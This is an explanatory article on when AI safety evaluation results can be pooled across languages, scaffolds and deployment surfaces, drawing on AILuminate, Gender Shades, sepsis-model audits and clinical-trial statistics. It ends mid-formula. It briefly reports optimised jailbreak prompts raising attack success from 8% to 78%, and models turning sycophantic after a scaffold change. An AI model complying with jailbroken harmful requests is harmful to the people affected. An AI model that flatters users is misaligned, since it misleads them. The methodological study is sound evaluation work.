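# When safety evaluation results can be pooled across languages, deployments and scaffolds

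## What does it mean to pool safety results?

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system produces output that it should have refused to produce. Testers write prompts or tasks, run the system on them, and label each response safe or unsafe according to a written policy. Because there are thousands of responses, they usually use another language model, called an LLM judge, to label them. The unsafe rate is the share of responses labeled unsafe, so 20 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts give a rate of 2%. Most of these prompts ask for something harmful, so a 2% rate means that the system complied with about one in fifty harmful requests. It does not measure how often the system's everyday answers are dangerous.

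Every test takes place under certain conditions. One is language, since users may ask the same question in Korean or English. Another is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and steps. A coding agent, for example, puts the model in a loop where it can read files, run commands and look at the results before it acts again. A third is the deployment surface, the product or channel through which people reach the model. A phone chat app may come with the company's own instructions and filters, while a program that calls the same model through an API (an interface for other software) may get neither. A cell is one combination of conditions, such as Korean in a coding agent.

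Pooling means merging results from several conditions into one estimate or claim. It is tempting because testing every combination of conditions takes many runs. Twenty languages, four scaffolds and three surfaces make 240 combinations, so at 1,000 prompts each, a full test of one version of one model takes 240,000 runs.

It isn't always clear whether a changed condition leaves the system the same or makes it a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, an FAQ from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, uses a strict definition. A tested system is one fixed configuration, including the system prompt and the temperature (a setting for how random the output is), and any change that affects the workflow makes a different system. By that definition,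 pooling across scaffolds combines the results of several systems.

### The weights are a choice

Write $r_i$ for the unsafe rate in condition $i$ and $w_i$ for the weight of that condition. The pooled rate over $k$ conditions is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The rates come out of the tests. The weights don't; somebody has to pick them. A tester who simply divides all the unsafe responses by all the responses has picked too, perhaps without noticing, because each condition then counts in proportion to the number of prompts it happened to get.

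Suppose testers put 1,000 prompts to a chatbot in each of five languages, with these results:

| Language | Prompts | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 96% |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| D | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| E | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 1% |

With equal weights the pooled rate is 4%, or 200 unsafe responses out of 5,000. Weighting by number of tests gives the same answer here, but only because every language got the same number. Had the testers run 6,000 prompts in language A and found the same 1% there, the total would be 250 unsafe responses out of 10,000, or 2.5%, with no change in the chatbot at all. Weighting by share of use gives

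$$0.96 \times 1\% + 3 \times 0.01 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 16\% = 1.15\%.$$

Language E stays at 16% throughout.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) reports a pooled figure of this kind. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.45% of violating requests with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking. The overall rate, 98.76%, is the average of the two with equal weights. If nine requests in ten had come in standard mode, the unsafe rate would be 1.49% instead of 1.24%. The stated margin on the overall rate, ±0.29 percentage points (pp), also fits equal weights, because combining the two modes' margins of 0.46 and 0.36 as independent errors gives the same number. If both modes answered the same prompts, which would be the natural way to run such a test, their errors would tend to move together and the true margin would be somewhat wider. Anthropic ran these tests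 in English only, so the figure pools over thinking modes and topics but not over languages.

### Averages, bounds and rankings

People use pooled results to support at least three different claims, and data that are enough to support one can be useless for another.

The most modest claim is an average over a stated mix of use, such as "across the requests we expect, about 1.15% get an unsafe response." It needs a measured rate for every condition with substantial weight in the average, plus evidence for the weights themselves. The right weights here are each condition's share of harmful requests, which may differ from its share of all traffic. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking, notes that threat actors do not work only in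 English. If people with harmful aims learned that language E was the weak spot and half of all harmful requests arrived in it, the average would rise from 1.15% to 8.5%.

An average also needs enough data where the weight lies. If the prompts are independent, with $n_i$ of them in condition $i$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 \, \frac{r_i(1-r_i)}{n_i}}$$

This gives the use-weighted figure a 95% interval of roughly 1.15% ± 0.6 pp, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from language A. So a tester who only cares about this average should use any spare prompts on A, even though E is where the chatbot fails.

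A bound is a much stronger claim, such as "in every one of these languages, the unsafe rate is below 2%." It doesn't depend on usage shares. Because no rate can be negative, a pooled rate $R$ shows that the rate in a condition with weight $w_i$ is at most $R/w_i$, but it shows little more than that. The equal-weight 4% rules out a rate above 20% in any language, while the use-weighted 1.15% only limits language E's rate to 115%, which rules out nothing. To support a bound, evaluators have to test each condition separately, with enough prompts in each to exclude a rate above the limit. Lower limits require more prompts. In the example, the 2% claim is false, and more testing in A would not change that.

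A bound also needs a list of the conditions it applies to. Testers rarely cover every language. Frontier Model Forum puts most multilingual safety benchmarks at 10 to 20 languages, out of more than 7,000 spoken. Similar results across one dimension, such as language, also don't imply similar results across another, such as topic. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in seven languages and found minimal differences between them, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's results. The overall harmless rate was 97.84%, but the model failed more than a quarter of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances. These results would partly support a bound across those seven languages for the test's overall mix of topics, but they contradict a low bound on the failure rate that holds for every topic.

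The choice of weights can also change which system ranks as safer. A second chatbot with an unsafe rate of 3% in all five languages would rank as safer than the first at equal weights (3% against 4%), but less safe when the languages are weighted by use (3% against 1.15%). The first chatbot's average is $1\% + 15\,\text{pp} \times w_E$, where $w_E$ is language E's share of harmful requests, so the order flips once that share exceeds about 13%. A ranking holds under any weights only if one system does at least as well as the other in every condition. Otherwise it depends on the weights used, which should be stated alongside it.

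*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, put ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations, which an LLM judge scored on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour. The models' leaderboard rankings shifted with the benchmark, the user's age and the choice of weights.

A ranking also needs the same prompts and the same judging for each system, and some account of chance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, points out that leaderboards typically don't account for chance. It resamples the test items within each dataset many times, averages across datasets, and computes a 95% confidence interval for each model. Evaluators can then report a top tier of models that are statistically indistinguishable from the leader, instead of a single winner. A sample far too small for a bound may be enough to rank systems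 that are far apart, but even a huge sample may not settle the order of two that are nearly equal.

### A real pooled grade: AILuminate

Probably the most developed attempt to turn safety tests into one published grade is AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots that MLCommons built with the AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories that range from violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. In each category, some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. The chatbot gives one response to each prompt, and an ensemble of LLM judges labels it. The score is the fraction of responses labeled unsafe.

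The top-level grade pools results over hazards and types of user. Each hazard has a weight of one twelfth because MLCommons commissioned the same number of prompts for each, not because people ask about each equally often. The grade is an equal-weight average, and nobody presents it as an estimate of harm in actual use.

What turns the score into a grade is mostly a comparison. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. The tested system's score divided by the reference score sets the grade:

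| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% unsafe responses |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

Only Excellent is an absolute standard, and none of the 15 systems in the English launch results, all of them models from 2024, reached it. Even a system graded Excellent could be weaker in one hazard than its overall score suggests. The grade allows 12 unsafe responses out of 12,000, and if all 12 fell in one hazard, the unsafe rate there would be 1.2%. Very Good allows a larger gap. If the reference score were 2% (a made-up figure), a system could earn Very Good with a 12% unsafe rate in one hazard and no unsafe responses in the other eleven. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, where readers could see such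 a weakness.

The judges also distort the scores, because MLCommons tuned them to miss few unsafe responses and they flag many safe ones as a result. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. This seems right, but the bias doesn't fully cancel in a ratio. Suppose the true rates are 1% for a system and 2% for the reference, a ratio of 0.5, which is just enough for Very Good. If the judges catch every unsafe response but also flag 2% of the safe ones, the measured scores become about 3% and 4%, the ratio rises to 0.75, and the grade drops to Good. Ghosh and colleagues also caution that a result's error band can span several grades.

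AILuminate reports English and French results separately instead of pooling them, which looks wise because the two languages can rank systems differently. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported that version 1.1 added French in February 2025. In English, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b a Very Good and Mistral Large with output moderation a Good. In French, the order is reversed. Grades in different languages needn't correspond to the same unsafe rates, but the reversal doesn't depend on that, because both systems are graded by the same standard within each language. Evaluator error might account for some of it. Any combined English and French ranking of these two systems would depend on how much weight each language received. MLCommons also grades configurations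 separately, and without output moderation the same Mistral model gets only a Fair in English.

The benchmark has since become a family of tests. In 2026 MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reported that 109 models had been tested and listed safety tests in English, French and Chinese, though the organisation's main benchmark page describes Chinese support as still in development. That page still labels the core safety test v1.0, while the FAQ labels it v1.1. A test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) is in draft, and a standard for agents is being developed.

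Ghosh and colleagues want the top-level grade to help non-specialists with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system. The limitations they list make it hard for the grade to do this. The test covers single exchanges, not long conversations, and its guidelines follow US cultural norms. It also leaves out expert attackers, who they write would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. In one of their exploratory studies, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. The benchmark also doesn't score usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything would do very well.

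MLCommons goes further on its French results page, saying that the tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one shows only that the test didn't find a critical weakness. The developers of version 0.5, the benchmark's 2024 predecessor, had already listed ways it could give people a false sense of safety, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) started from that list to build a general catalogue of benchmark failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several frontier models had Good or Very Good grades under standard use, but that safety performance fell for every model testers tried with jailbreak prompts.

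## How can an average hide a failing group?

A pooled rate has two ingredients, the rates and the weights, and a comparison of two pooled rates can mislead through either. Suppose testers measure a system before and after some change. Write $r_i$ and $w_i$ for the old unsafe rates and weights, and $r_i'$ and $w_i'$ for the new ones. The pooled rate then changes by

$$R' - R = \sum_i w_i\,(r_i' - r_i) + \sum_i (w_i' - w_i)\,r_i'$$

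The left-hand sum is the effect of changed rates, and the right-hand sum is the effect of a changed mix of tests.

Dilution happens when the failing group's weight $w_i$ is small. If language E in the earlier example had started at 1% like the others and then jumped to 16%, the use-weighted average would have risen by only 0.15 pp. Nobody watching only the average would have noticed that rise, because its margin of error was about 0.6 pp.

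Cancellation happens when rates move in opposite directions. Suppose a new system prompt cuts the unsafe rate in English from 6% to 2% and raises it in Korean from 2% to 6%. With equal weights, the average is 4% both times, so a tester who looks only at the average will conclude that the prompt has no effect. More data won't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the average change, which is zero. The same can happen across models. After a change of scaffold, two models moved in opposite directions on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

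### When the mix of tests changes

The right-hand sum can do something stranger, which is to reverse a comparison. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Take two models with these made-up results:

| | Chat tests | Agent tests | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 100 unsafe (1%) | 180 of 900 unsafe (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Model B | 18 of 900 unsafe (2%) | 25 of 100 unsafe (25%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

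Model A has a lower unsafe rate than Model B both in chat and as an agent, but its pooled rate is more than four times as high. This is because both models fail far more often as agents than in chat, and nine in ten of A's tests were agent tests, compared with one in ten of B's.

Using the same weights for both models removes the reversal. If chat gets weight $w$ and agent tasks get $1-w$, then B's rate minus A's is

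$$1\,\text{pp} \times w + 5\,\text{pp} \times (1-w)$$

which is positive whatever $w$ is. At equal weights A has 10.5% and B 13.5%. At B's own mix, A has 2.9% and B 4.3%. So of the 13.8 pp by which A looked worse, the mix of tests accounts for 15.2 pp, and A's lower rates take back 1.4 pp. (With only 100 tests in two of the four cells, A's lead in each setting could easily be chance. The reversal is arithmetic and would survive any sample size.)

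This kind of comparison can easily arise by accident. A developer that adds many agent tasks to its test suite between two releases could report a higher unsafe rate for the new model even if that model improved on every kind of task. If nine in ten of the tasks A's customers give it are agent tasks, 18.1% is the right figure for how often they get an unsafe result, but it isn't a reason for a buyer with a fixed mix of work to prefer B.

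The best-known real case concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for fall 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in *Science* in 1975. Of 8,442 men who applied, the university admitted 44%, and of 4,321 women, 35%, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. That looks like bias against women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

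| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and a slightly lower one in the other two. But just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93% of the women applied to the other four, which rejected most of theirs. Freedman and colleagues weight each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, both men and women, and get overall rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

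That adjusted figure is also an average, and it hides the fact that the women's whole advantage comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both rates are about 33%. The adjustment works for testing a charge of bias in admissions decisions, because each department made its own decisions, but it can't explain why women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

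### Gender Shades

In AI, the classic demonstration of dilution is an audit from 2018. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face analysis. So the two researchers built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, with about 270 or more people in each of four groups. These were the error rates:

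| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

With IJB-A's mix of people and the same group error rates, Microsoft's overall figure would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%. (Real IJB-A photos vary more in pose and lighting, so the rates on them would probably have been higher.)

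Splitting results by one attribute at a time can still hide a failing group. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The effect was stronger for Face++, whose 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people averaged its best group, darker-skinned men, with its worst, darker-skinned women.

Lower photo quality in the African portraits is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included both darker and lighter people. On these, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter women but got 23.8% of darker women wrong. The researchers note that skin colour itself may not be the cause, since it could go along with facial features or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

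Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The companies knew which benchmark the auditors would use, so some of the gain may be specific to it. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker women, although their overall rates of 8.66% and 6.60% would not have looked alarming.

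Later work has mostly concerned face recognition, a different task in which a program decides whether two photos show the same person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a 2019 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, found false positive rates that differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts. NIST now routinely publishes these differences. Its *FRTE Demographics*, whose table dates from March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then lists the rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that programs have become much more accurate but still do worse on some groups. It counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the US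 tied to false matches as of March 2026, mostly of Black people, and attributes them to careless police work as well as the software.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups to look for, but sometimes the failing group isn't labelled in the data, a problem known as hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

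The classifier's overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors were already treating. The classifier was much weaker on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

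Researchers have since tried to find such groups automatically, with mixed success. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried simple clustering, which groups images that the model represents similarly. It worked on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error one, but it failed to separate the groups in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that newer methods of this kind can struggle because training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so the variation that causes failures may be missing from the representation used for clustering. Recorded attributes aren't a dependable substitute, because clinically important failures don't always match them (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

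### One sepsis model in many hospitals

A failing group can be large. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. Researchers checked the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine US hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

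*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUC at each hospital in a nine-hospital study, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The pooled estimate, which adds two studies from the University of Michigan, is 0.65. The two worst hospitals, at 0.54 and 0.56, accounted for 41% of the encounters in the nine-hospital study. The model was barely better than chance at those two, but no one could tell that from the pooled figure alone.

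Epic released a revised model in 2022, though more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, after each system had tuned it on its own past patients (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It was clearly better at every site, but its performance still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so no single threshold would have suited all four.

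Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model without local tuning in three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 overall but only 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. The overall AUC includes comparisons between patients in different age groups, so it isn't a weighted average of the groups' AUCs. Older patients get sepsis more often, and the model raised far more alarms for them, so its ability to rank older patients with sepsis above younger patients without it probably increased the overall figure. That ability doesn't help a doctor on a ward where all the patients are old.

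### Splitting can mislead too

Splitting results very finely can also mislead, because small groups give noisy rates, and the more groups there are, the more extreme the worst one will look.

Suppose the true unsafe rate is exactly 2% in each of the 240 combinations of language, scaffold and surface described earlier. If testers run 50 prompts per combination, they should expect about 87 combinations with no unsafe responses and about four with a rate of 8% or more. The chance that at least one reaches 8% is nearly 99%. A report on these results could name the "safest" and "most dangerous" combinations, but the differences between them would be due entirely to chance. With 1,000 prompts per combination, these differences would be smaller, but the highest observed rate would still typically be a little over 3%.

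Significance tests alone don't solve this. At the usual 5% level, a test raises a false alarm about one time in twenty when there is no difference, so 240 such tests would produce about 12 false alarms. If a developer then changes something and retests the worst cell, its failure rate will probably fall even if the change did nothing, because the first result was partly bad luck.

Real data can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also split the results of a hip fracture detector that caught 98.1% of fractures overall. It caught 90.0% of subtle fractures, and with 38 cases the 95% interval is roughly 77% to 96%, below the overall figure. It caught 95.7% of fractures just below the hip joint's bony prominences, but with 29 cases the interval is about 82% to 99%, so that gap may be due to chance. Clinical trials face the problem too. In PLATO, a trial of a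 heart drug, American patients seemed to do worse on the treatment that helped patients elsewhere.

Testers usually respond by naming the groups in advance. If they commit to five languages before seeing any results and test each at the 5% level, they can expect at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Testing each at the 1% level cuts that to about 5%. The same correction across 240 cells would require a level of about 0.02%, which only very large differences or very large samples would meet. Naming groups early also lets testers collect enough data on each, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they built a benchmark around their four groups.

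People can only name groups they have thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call naming and labeling groups beforehand "schema completion" and warn that it gives no protection against a group its designers left out. For example, nobody had listed patients with chest drains, and a radiologist found that group by searching through errors, which the statistical advice discourages.

I think both can be right, provided that testers treat a group found by searching as a guess and check it on new data. This is slow and expensive in medicine, where new data means new patients, but much less so for a language model. If Korean in a coding agent looks bad after 50 prompts, testers can write several hundred new ones and run them in that cell alone. The prompts have to be new because rerunning the old ones would mostly reproduce whatever was odd about them.

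## How do clinical trials decide whether sites can be pooled?

Medical researchers can rarely get enough patients from one hospital, so they combine results from many. A typical example is a trial of SQUID, a liquid that doctors inject to block an artery feeding a slow bleed around the brain. The trial enrolled 319 patients in two and a half years at 25 sites in the US and 7 in Europe, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*. Each site averaged about ten patients, too few to draw conclusions from one site alone.

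Trials use many sites partly for speed and partly because a wider range of patients and clinics is closer to how doctors will eventually use the treatment. ICH, the international body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, gives the second reason in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), usually called E9. The variety of patients and clinics makes a trial's result more general, but it also makes results from different sites harder to merge.

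### Before the data come in

A trial's design provides most of the justification for pooling its sites. All sites follow one protocol, a written plan that sets who may enter the trial, what treatment they get and how doctors measure the outcome. Each site randomises its own patients between the new treatment and a control, so it produces its own comparison of the two. The usual sample size calculations assume that these comparisons estimate the same quantity.

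Outcomes can still differ between sites because of patient selection, surgical technique, and clinicians' skill and learning curve, according to FDA's guidance on pivotal device studies. In *Statistical Study Design Considerations for Medical Device Clinical Studies*, FDA statisticians Li, Mukhi and Yan say that the analysis plan should state how the sponsor will assess whether sites can be pooled, and that enrolment per site should be capped so that no single site dominates the result. ICH similarly advises against very uneven site sizes. If results differ between sites, the overall estimate depends on how much weight each site gets, and different weightings produce closer estimates when sites are roughly equal in size.

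The rules for merging small sites belong in the protocol too. If they aren't there, statisticians should set them before learning which patients got which treatment, because anyone who has seen the results could hide a bad site by merging it with a good one.

ICH's *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials* (2017), known as E17, applies the same thinking to countries. Sponsors may pool regions if they say so in advance and can justify it from what they know about the disease and the drug. The guideline's example is Canada and the United States, which can be pooled because medical practice and the use of other medicines are similar, not because the countries are neighbours. Region usually stands in for other factors, such as how ill patients are when they enter the trial, so results that differ between two regions may agree once analysts compare patients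 with equally severe disease.

E17 also covers how to divide patients among regions. Enrolling patients in proportion to how many people in each region have the disease is quick, but can leave some regions with very few patients. Enrolling equal numbers in each region gives the best chance of detecting differences between regions, but may slow recruitment badly. ICH recommends a balance between the two.

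### Testing for an interaction

After the trial, analysts check for a treatment-by-site interaction, meaning that the treatment's effect depends on the site. Outcomes can differ between sites without such an interaction. If one hospital takes sicker patients, complications will be more common there in both arms, but the difference between the arms may be the same as at other sites.

Suppose a trial compares a new device with a standard one at two sites, with these made-up complication rates:

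| | New device | Standard device | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 18 of 300 (6%) | 39 of 300 (13%) | −7 pp |
| Site 2 | 33 of 300 (11%) | 36 of 300 (12%) | −1 pp |
| Both | 51 of 600 (8.5%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) | −4 pp |

The analyst first fits a model without an interaction. Write $t = 1$ for the new device and $t = 0$ for the standard one. The complication rate at site $i$ is then

$$a_i + b\,t$$

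Each site has its own baseline $a_i$, but the device has one effect, $b$, which comes out at −4 pp. The next step is to fit a model with an extra term $c_i$ for each site, where $c_1$ is set to zero:

$$a_i + (b + c_i)\,t$$

This lets the effect be −7 pp at site 1 and −1 pp at site 2. The second model always fits at least as well because it has more freedom, so the analyst has to ask whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. With two sites, this comes down to dividing the 6 pp gap between the effects by its standard error, about 3.5 pp. The result is 1.7, for a p-value of 0.09. With more sites, a single test compares the fit of the two models and covers all the interaction terms at once. (Meta-analysts ask the same question with statistics called Q and I².)

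At the usual 5% level, the analyst finds no interaction and reports the pooled effect, a reduction of 4 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 7.5. At a 10% level, the analyst would find an interaction in the same data. Because the choice of threshold can change the result, the analyst should fix it beforehand.

Analysts used to test first for an interaction, meaning a difference in treatment effect between sites, and then choose their main model accordingly. *Quantitative Evaluation of the Methods to Deal with the Treatment-by-Centre Interaction* (Sohzu, Omori and Yoshimura, 2001) points out that ICH's E9 guideline departed from this by allowing the main test of a treatment to use a model with no interaction term. ICH's reason is that routinely adding interaction terms makes the main test less efficient if the effect is the same at every site. If the treatment seems to work,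 analysts then look for differences between sites.

For devices, pooling can depend on the result of the interaction test. FDA (2025), in guidance on differences between men and women in device studies, describes "poolability conditions" that a sponsor writes into the plan when its definition of success relies on pooled data. These resemble the conditions used for pooling sites. If the test finds a significant interaction, analysts check whether it remains after adjusting for other characteristics, such as body size. The data may still be poolable unless the interaction remains, in which case the sponsor may need more data. Even when the interaction isn't significant, FDA wants the decision to be based on its observed size and clinical importance.

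### Why drug batches face a stricter test

E9, E17 and FDA's guidance on sex differences all warn that interaction tests can have low power, meaning they often miss real differences. When a trial is split equally between two sites, the difference between the sites' treatment effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect therefore has only about a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size.

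One remedy is to make the test easier to fail, as drug companies do when they estimate shelf life. They measure several stored batches over time and fit a line to each batch's results. If the batches behave alike, the company can pool them, and the extra data usually support a longer shelf life. ICH's guideline on stability data, Q1E, follows an earlier recommendation to test whether batches are poolable at a significance level of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. PharmTech's *Pooling of batches for stability data analysis* explains that the test compares the slopes of the lines (how fast each batch degrades) and their intercepts (where each one starts). The company may fit one line to all the data only if neither comparison finds a difference at that level.

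Using a 0.25 significance level makes it easier to detect a difference, and so harder to justify pooling. In the two-site trial above, it would raise the chance of detecting the interaction from 29% to about 60%. However, a quarter of tests on identical batches will wrongly show a difference. This makes sense for shelf life, because a company that wrongly keeps its batches apart mostly ends up with a labelled shelf life some months too short, whereas one that wrongly pools them could sell medicine that has degraded.

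Even with the higher threshold, a company with few or noisy measurements is still more likely to pass than one with excellent data.

### Showing that a difference is small

Failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. In the device example, the 95% interval for the gap between the two sites' effects runs from about −1 to 13 pp, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap three times as large as the pooled effect. ICH calls it "inappropriate" to conclude from a non-significant test that two treatments are equivalent.

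Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will count as no difference, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of $\Delta$, one test tries to reject the claim that the difference is $-\Delta$ or lower, and the other tries to reject the claim that it is $+\Delta$ or higher. Only if both succeed, usually at the 5% level each, does the researcher declare equivalence. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The interval is 90% and not 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end. (For regulatory work E9 prefers one-sided tests at 2.5%, which corresponds to a 95% interval.)

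Suppose testers want to know whether a chatbot is equally safe in English and French, and decide in advance that a gap under 1 pp doesn't matter. They use separate prompts in each language and find unsafe rates of 2.0% and 2.4%. The conclusion depends on how many prompts they ran:

| Prompts per language | Difference | 90% interval | Ordinary test | TOST, margin 1 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.4 pp | −0.4 to 1.2 pp | no difference found (p = 0.39) | equivalence not shown |
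| 12,000 | 0.4 pp | 0.1 to 0.7 pp | difference found (p = 0.03) | equivalent |

A tester relying on the ordinary test would pool the languages with 2,000 prompts, even though the gap could still be above 1 pp. With 12,000 prompts, the gap is almost certainly too small to matter, but the tester would refuse to pool them. TOST gives the right answer in both cases, given the margin. Researchers have applied TOST to AI scaffolds.

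The decision then depends on the margin, and E9 requires the protocol to give a clinical justification for it. A margin of 1 pp may be reasonable for mildly rude answers but much too wide for instructions on making a weapon, especially if the unsafe rate is only 0.5%. When regulators can't agree on a margin for a multi-regional trial, sponsors should plan the sample size around the most stringent one, according to E17.

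Sloppy work is also more dangerous in an equivalence trial than in an ordinary one, because many flaws in design or conduct push results towards equivalence, as ICH notes. An LLM judge's errors can do the same. If the judge misses half of all unsafe responses in both languages, a true gap of 1.6 percentage points will look like 0.8, and the languages will pass a large enough equivalence test.

### When the effect changes direction

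An interaction is quantitative if the treatment helps everywhere but by different amounts, and qualitative if it helps some groups and harms others. If analysts find a marked quantitative interaction they can't explain, ICH suggests checking whether the overall result holds under different weights for the sites. If they can't explain a qualitative interaction, they may need new trials to predict the treatment's effect reliably.

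Opposite signs alone prove little, since with enough groups one or two will usually point the wrong way by chance. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for this in 1985. For each group $i$, take the estimated effect $d_i$ and its standard error $s_i$. Then add up the squared standardised effects separately for the groups with positive and negative effects:

$$S^+ = \sum_{d_i > 0} \frac{d_i^2}{s_i^2}, \qquad S^- = \sum_{d_i < 0} \frac{d_i^2}{s_i^2}$$

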